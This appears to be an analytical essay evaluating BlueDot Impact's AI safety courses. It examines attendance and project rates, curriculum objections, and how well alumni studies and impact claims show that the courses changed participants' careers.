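The project phase was the weakest part of the February 2023 course. BlueDot called it "totally unstructured and not helpful", and only 17% of participants submitted anything, though later rounds did better.

| Round | Attended the last taught session | Submitted a project |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, February 2023 | 44% (estimate) | 17% |
| Pandemics, October 2023 | 62% | 25% |
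| Alignment, March 2024 | 71% or 74% | 36% |
| Alignment, June 2024 | 67% | 50% |

In its review of the June 2024 course, BlueDot Impact compared 67% attendance at session 8 with 71% in March. But session 8 in March was the first project meeting, and Jones reported in a separate review that only 54% attended it. The 71% is therefore probably a revised figure for March's last taught session, which Jones had put at 74%. BlueDot suspected that attendance fell in June because the course was a week longer.

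These figures do not fit well with the completion rates Bernardi has quoted for BlueDot's courses, about 75% in one place and closer to 80% in another. When a reader asked what he meant by completion, he said he meant attending all eight taught discussions, and that he had given the figure from memory. Completion in this sense cannot be higher than attendance at the last discussion, so it was no more than 44% for February 2023, if Jones's estimate is right, and no more than 74% in any round in the table. Completion may have been higher before 2023, but BlueDot was not keeping proper attendance records then.

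Jones also pointed out that only 2% to 15% of people usually complete an eight-week online course. The comparison favours BlueDot, because most such courses let anyone enrol, while BlueDot chose its participants and gave them a group that expected them each week.

The fall from 74% to 54% between the last taught session and the first project meeting in March 2024 probably happened because BlueDot had moved participants into new cohorts for their projects, often at a different time of the week. Several facilitators thought this was a mistake, and one described losing groups that had already bonded. In June, BlueDot kept the cohorts together. It also gave participants templates for proposing and writing up a project, examples of good projects, and more regular checks on their goals. Submissions rose to 50%, but BlueDot changed so many things at once that it is unclear which of them helped.

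Quality seems to have improved too. BlueDot rated 42% of the March projects and 56% of the June projects as high-quality, and the share of all participants who produced one rose from 15% to 28%. Part of that increase may be due to a change in judging, since June was the first round for which BlueDot formally recruited judges. Participants still found it hard to do anything substantial in the 20 hours available, and some of the projects BlueDot suggested would have taken a beginner longer than that.

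### Two objections to the curriculum

Some researchers had argued from the start that serious people could learn from the original texts. One reader of Bernardi's account added that learners did not have to find these texts themselves, because three organisations had published reading guides by 2017. The reader had found one of these guides very useful, but still thought the courses were a real improvement.

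The March 2024 survey suggests that a list of texts might not be enough. When asked what was most valuable, 63% of respondents mentioned the readings and exercises, which a good guide could largely provide. But 50% mentioned the group discussions, both because they learned from them and because the discussions motivated them to keep up with the work. The low use of optional readings also suggests that most participants read little beyond what their cohort would discuss. However, the respondents had chosen a course with discussions, so they may value discussions more than other people would.

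The other objection is that the revised alignment course of 2024 left out agent foundations. One critic who regretted this considered setting up a separate course on the more conceptual side of alignment. The omission matters if current methods of training and checking AI systems do not address the underlying problem. A facilitator on the June 2024 course raised a similar worry about the techniques it taught.

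The same critic nonetheless called BlueDot's decision reasonable. If advanced AI may arrive soon, slow theoretical work is less likely to be ready in time, and most beginners would get little from a single week on it. Reynolds's cohort is a small piece of evidence on the other side, since its members chose agent foundations when they had the option. Governance was the default in 2023, but a cohort that wanted the theory could study it without taking a week from everyone else, which suited such groups well.

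## Judging whether the courses changed careers

The courses were worth running only if some participants went on to do useful work they would not otherwise have done. The organisers first tried to find this out after the summer 2021 round, by asking participants how likely they now were to pursue a career in AI safety and how likely they had been before the course. Of the 168 participants, 83 answered, and on average they reported a 10% rise.

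If that means ten percentage points, and people judged themselves accurately, the course produced about eight extra careers among the 83. The number could easily be lower, because people who enjoyed a course may remember being less keen beforehand than they were, and they are also more likely to return the form. The average also covers very different cases. One participant had been considering AI safety for five years and came away much more certain that it was the wrong career. Another had already intended to leave a job for the field in early 2022 and found that the course made it easier to start planning, which is a real benefit but probably not an extra career.

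Three-quarters of the facilitators who gave feedback thought that at least one person in their cohort was likely to spend a career on AI safety. But the facilitators had met the participants only through the course, so they could hardly know what those participants would have done without it.

### The January 2022 round, two years on

In May 2024 BlueDot published a more ambitious study, of everyone who had received an offer for the January 2022 alignment course. Their application forms had asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, their experience in AI safety and their career plans. Staff judged from these that 18 people were already working on AI safety when they got their places. To find out what people were doing two years later, staff searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and surveyed alumni in January 2024. They concluded that 123 people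 were now working on AI safety more or less full-time, 105 more than at the start.

BlueDot Impact then divided the 105 newcomers according to their original applications. In these, 85 had wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for getting into the field, but were not yet contributing. The other 20 had either intended to do something else or not planned a career at all. BlueDot compared the plans of these 20 with what they had done since and with their survey answers, and judged that most of them would not be in the field without the course.

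BlueDot reported that 37% of the 342 people now worked on AI safety, but 123 out of 342 is 36%. Any total from 329 to 336 would give 37%, so BlueDot may have left out a few people without saying so. More importantly, 342 is the number of offers. Nobody kept proper attendance records in 2022, so some of the 123 may have dropped out early or never attended, and the course would deserve little credit for their careers. The figure of 105 newcomers assumes that all 18 people who started in the field were still in it two years later. If any had left, there were more than 105 newcomers.

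The most important number is the 20, and BlueDot was inconsistent about it. In the body of the study, it credited the course with "most of the 20", which could mean as few as 11 people, but in the conclusion it credited the course with all 20.

At £440 a student, 342 students cost about £150,000. The cost per career depends heavily on which people the course gets credit for:

| People credited to the course | Number | Cost per person |
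|---|---|---|
| All newcomers to AI safety | 105 | £1,430 |
| All newcomers without earlier plans to enter the field | 20 | £7,500 |
| A bare majority of those 20 | 11 | £13,700 |

Even £13,700 per changed career would be cheap. BlueDot Impact now offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs and move into the field. At the 2023 cost of £1,200 a student, the same success rate of 20 in 342 would mean about £20,500 per changed career, although the 2023 cost probably includes one-off spending. Whether the course changed those careers at all is a bigger question for BlueDot's case than the cost.

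### What would have happened anyway

To judge whether the course changed careers, BlueDot would need to know what these people would have done without it. The May 2024 study compares the same people at two dates, but much else changed in between. Students graduated and looked for jobs, and ChatGPT came out halfway through the two years. The field they wanted to enter also grew quickly, by one estimate from the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. Since 85 of the 105 newcomers already wanted to work in AI safety, many of them would presumably have entered the field without the course.

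Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, raised this problem about training programmes in general in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), using the example of MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Thirty percent of its alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated might well have entered the field anyway, so the programme could appear to be good at producing researchers when it is good at choosing them. BlueDot's participants never had a stipend, and they gave up several hours a week for about two months.

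The 20 newcomers without earlier plans are better evidence that the courses changed careers than the 85 are. Applicants had reason to overstate their interest in safety careers, so those who expressed none were probably being honest. But BlueDot included people who had done no career planning, which is different from having ruled out a safety career. All 20 were also interested enough to apply for a course on AI safety.

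BlueDot was also judging its own work. Its *Blog* credits the study to Erwan, who had run the round with Bernardi, and a month later BlueDot used the results in an appeal for $5 million. It didn't give a response rate for the alumni survey or detailed criteria for what counted as working on AI safety, so nobody outside BlueDot can repeat the study. The errors may not all favour BlueDot, because staff could easily have missed a civil servant who worked on AI safety but had no public profile and ignored the survey.

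BlueDot said that the course helped the other 85 find good roles sooner and do more in them, based on their survey answers. It did not claim that they would have stayed out of the field without the course. Even so, the help could be worth a lot. If the course brought each of them into the field three months early, it added 21 years of work at about £7,100 a year. If the gain was one month each, the cost was about £21,000 a year. These figures are only illustrations, because BlueDot gave no estimate of the time saved. It could have asked participants how much sooner they found their roles. MATS asked its alumni a similar question, and 10% said that the programme had brought forward a publication by more than six months, while another 14% said one to six months.

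Thomas-Walters points out that a new recruit adds to the field only if the employer would not otherwise have hired somebody just as good. This matters more when there are plenty of junior candidates, and Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026 alone. The simplest check is to ask hiring managers who else was on the shortlist and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. None of the 17 programmes that Thomas-Walters audited, including BlueDot, has published this kind of evidence.

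A programme may save employers time even if it does not change who enters the field. Employers can use a place on a selective course as a first filter, and BlueDot shares data on its students with organisations such as Anthropic to help them find candidates. BlueDot would have to measure this benefit separately from any effect on careers.

Early critics feared that the courses would lead people to build more capable AI. BlueDot did not report how many alumni had done that, so readers cannot tell from its figures whether this fear was justified.

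Bernardi was more cautious than BlueDot about what such figures can prove. He wrote in 2024 that people take a course because they already care about the topic, "so you'll never know the counterfactual". He was right that we can't know this for any one person, but we can reasonably estimate a course's effect on a large group by also following similar people who did not take it.

### A fairer comparison

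BlueDot keeps its applications, so it already has most of what it needs to judge whether its courses changed careers. Thomas-Walters suggests a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants who scored just above the acceptance cutoff with those who scored just below it. A small difference in score is mostly luck, so the two groups should have similar prospects. If many more of the accepted applicants are working full-time on AI safety eighteen months later, the course is the likely reason. Staff can look up most of the outcomes online without surveying anyone.

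The design would suit BlueDot well, since its ratings only weakly predicted how participants would do. The applicants rated neutral are the obvious place to start, because staff accepted some and rejected others. Staff would need to check that they had not simply accepted the better applicants in that group.

An organiser who wants to try this should decide what counts as success before looking at the results. The person who looks up careers should not know who took the course. Applicants also need to know that the organiser may use their data for research, which is easiest to arrange with a tick box on the application form.

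The main difficulty is the small sample. In January 2022 there were only 108 unsuccessful applicants. Even if all of them were included, the share working on AI safety would have to differ between the two groups by about ten percentage points to confidently rule out chance. The 20 careers that BlueDot credited to the course amount to six points. A study of that one round could therefore miss the effect even if BlueDot was exactly right, and would be more likely to miss it if it used only applicants near the admission cutoff. BlueDot would have to combine several rounds, which became easier as it grew, with over a thousand applications for March 2024 alone.

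Some rejected applicants will also have read the syllabus online, joined a local group that used it, or got into a later round. This would make the course look less effective than it was, so the organiser should record it where possible.

Drawing lots among borderline applicants would give cleaner results. Some readers of the audit thought it unfair to leave an important career step to chance, while others thought it acceptable if applicants knew the rules in advance. Ryan Kidd, of MATS, objected that senior researchers volunteer as mentors at MATS and want the best fellows they can get. That objection is weaker at BlueDot, where staff choose the participants and pay the facilitators.

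An organiser from ML4Good, which also trains people in AI safety, worried that a comparison at the borderline would leave out the strongest students, because the best three in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined. When another reader raised a similar point, Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points are reasonable, and a borderline comparison cannot show what a course does for its strongest students. But an organisation deciding whether to add places mainly needs to know what happens to the people near the borderline, who would fill them.

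### What happened to the participants of 2023

The people in the May 2024 study took a course that began seven months before BlueDot existed and a year before the expansion. BlueDot expected later participants to do even better, because it had improved the teaching and there were more jobs in the field. The extra jobs are a poor argument for the course, though, because they also made it easier for people who hadn't taken it to find work.

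BlueDot Impact has published no comparable figures for 2023 and relied on testimonials in its review of that year. One student said they could now keep up in conversations with experts on AI governance, and another said they had found a partner for future research. These are plausible benefits of a course, but BlueDot picked the quotations, and neither student reported a change of career.

Less selective comments appear in a forum thread started by Clifford, who had just finished the alignment course, apparently in 2023. One participant had become much more motivated to work on AI but found it hard to separate the course's effect from "recent events and other factors". Another thought the course was worth the time but had hoped for more on whether AI threatens human survival, and had not changed their mind much. These are only a few people who chose to comment, but the first participant's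 difficulty would have been common in 2023, when AI was constantly in the news.

BlueDot's later claims cover many more people in much less detail. In June 2024 it described the 37% from the alumni study as working in "impactful AI safety roles", although the study had recorded only whether people worked on AI safety, not what their work achieved. In a 2025 job advert, it said that around 1,000 of the roughly 5,000 people it had trained since 2022 were in "high-impact jobs". That is 20%, but the 5,000 included biosecurity students and people who had only just finished.

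The 1,000 figure is also close to the estimated total of about 1,100 people working on AI safety in 2025. BlueDot was probably counting many jobs that the estimate left out, such as those in biosecurity and general policy, since it did not train almost the entire field. In the same advert, BlueDot said it planned to place another 1,000 people in high-impact roles during 2025. BlueDot Impact lists monthly courses, $25 million raised and a planned move into San Francisco among that year's achievements, but gives no number of placements.

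By March 2026 the claim had changed again. BlueDot Impact said on its homepage that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course" and that it had over 6,000 alumni. In November it still gave the 25% figure, but the number of alumni had risen to over 10,000. Anyone who finished after May had not yet had six months to find a role, so the 25% figure cannot cover all 10,000. It may come from one good round or from a survey that only some graduates answered.

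Thomas-Walters criticised BlueDot for publishing the 25% without defining an impactful role or explaining how it had arrived at the number. The criticism is fair, and these omissions make the newer claim weaker than the May 2024 study, for which BlueDot described its method and gave the number of people. BlueDot is not unusual in this. None of the 17 programmes in the audit had published a comparison group or followed up its rejected applicants, and only two gave a response rate for the surveys behind their claims.

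AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Kidd thought this was because it had struggled to raise money, while better-funded programmes had less reason to pay for an assessment. He said Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had investigated MATS in detail without publishing the results, and he expected it had done the same with its other large grantees. If Open Philanthropy has investigated BlueDot in this way, donors and other organisers cannot learn from the results.

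Open Philanthropy released some results from a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working, or seemed likely to work, on preventing global catastrophes. It asked them to name the four biggest influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. Respondents most often named university groups (25%), followed by the careers charity 80,000 Hours (20%). Only five people, or 2%, named the online AGI Safety Fundamentals course. The survey is not independent evidence, because Open Philanthropy funded many of the programmes, including BlueDot's, and found some respondents through them. The influences it captured also mostly date from 2020 to 2022, before the expansion.

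Still, surprisingly few people named the course, given that alumni of the January 2022 round alone would make up more than a tenth of the 1,100 people estimated to be in the field in 2025. Most likely, many people took the course on their way into AI safety but gave more credit to friends, mentors or local groups.

The survey may also understate the syllabus's effect, because many of those groups taught from it. Adam Kaufman, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, joined an AI Safety Fundamentals reading group at Harvard and met most of his close friends there. When Coefficient Giving later asked what had mattered most to him, he talked about being around smart people who were planning careers in AI safety.
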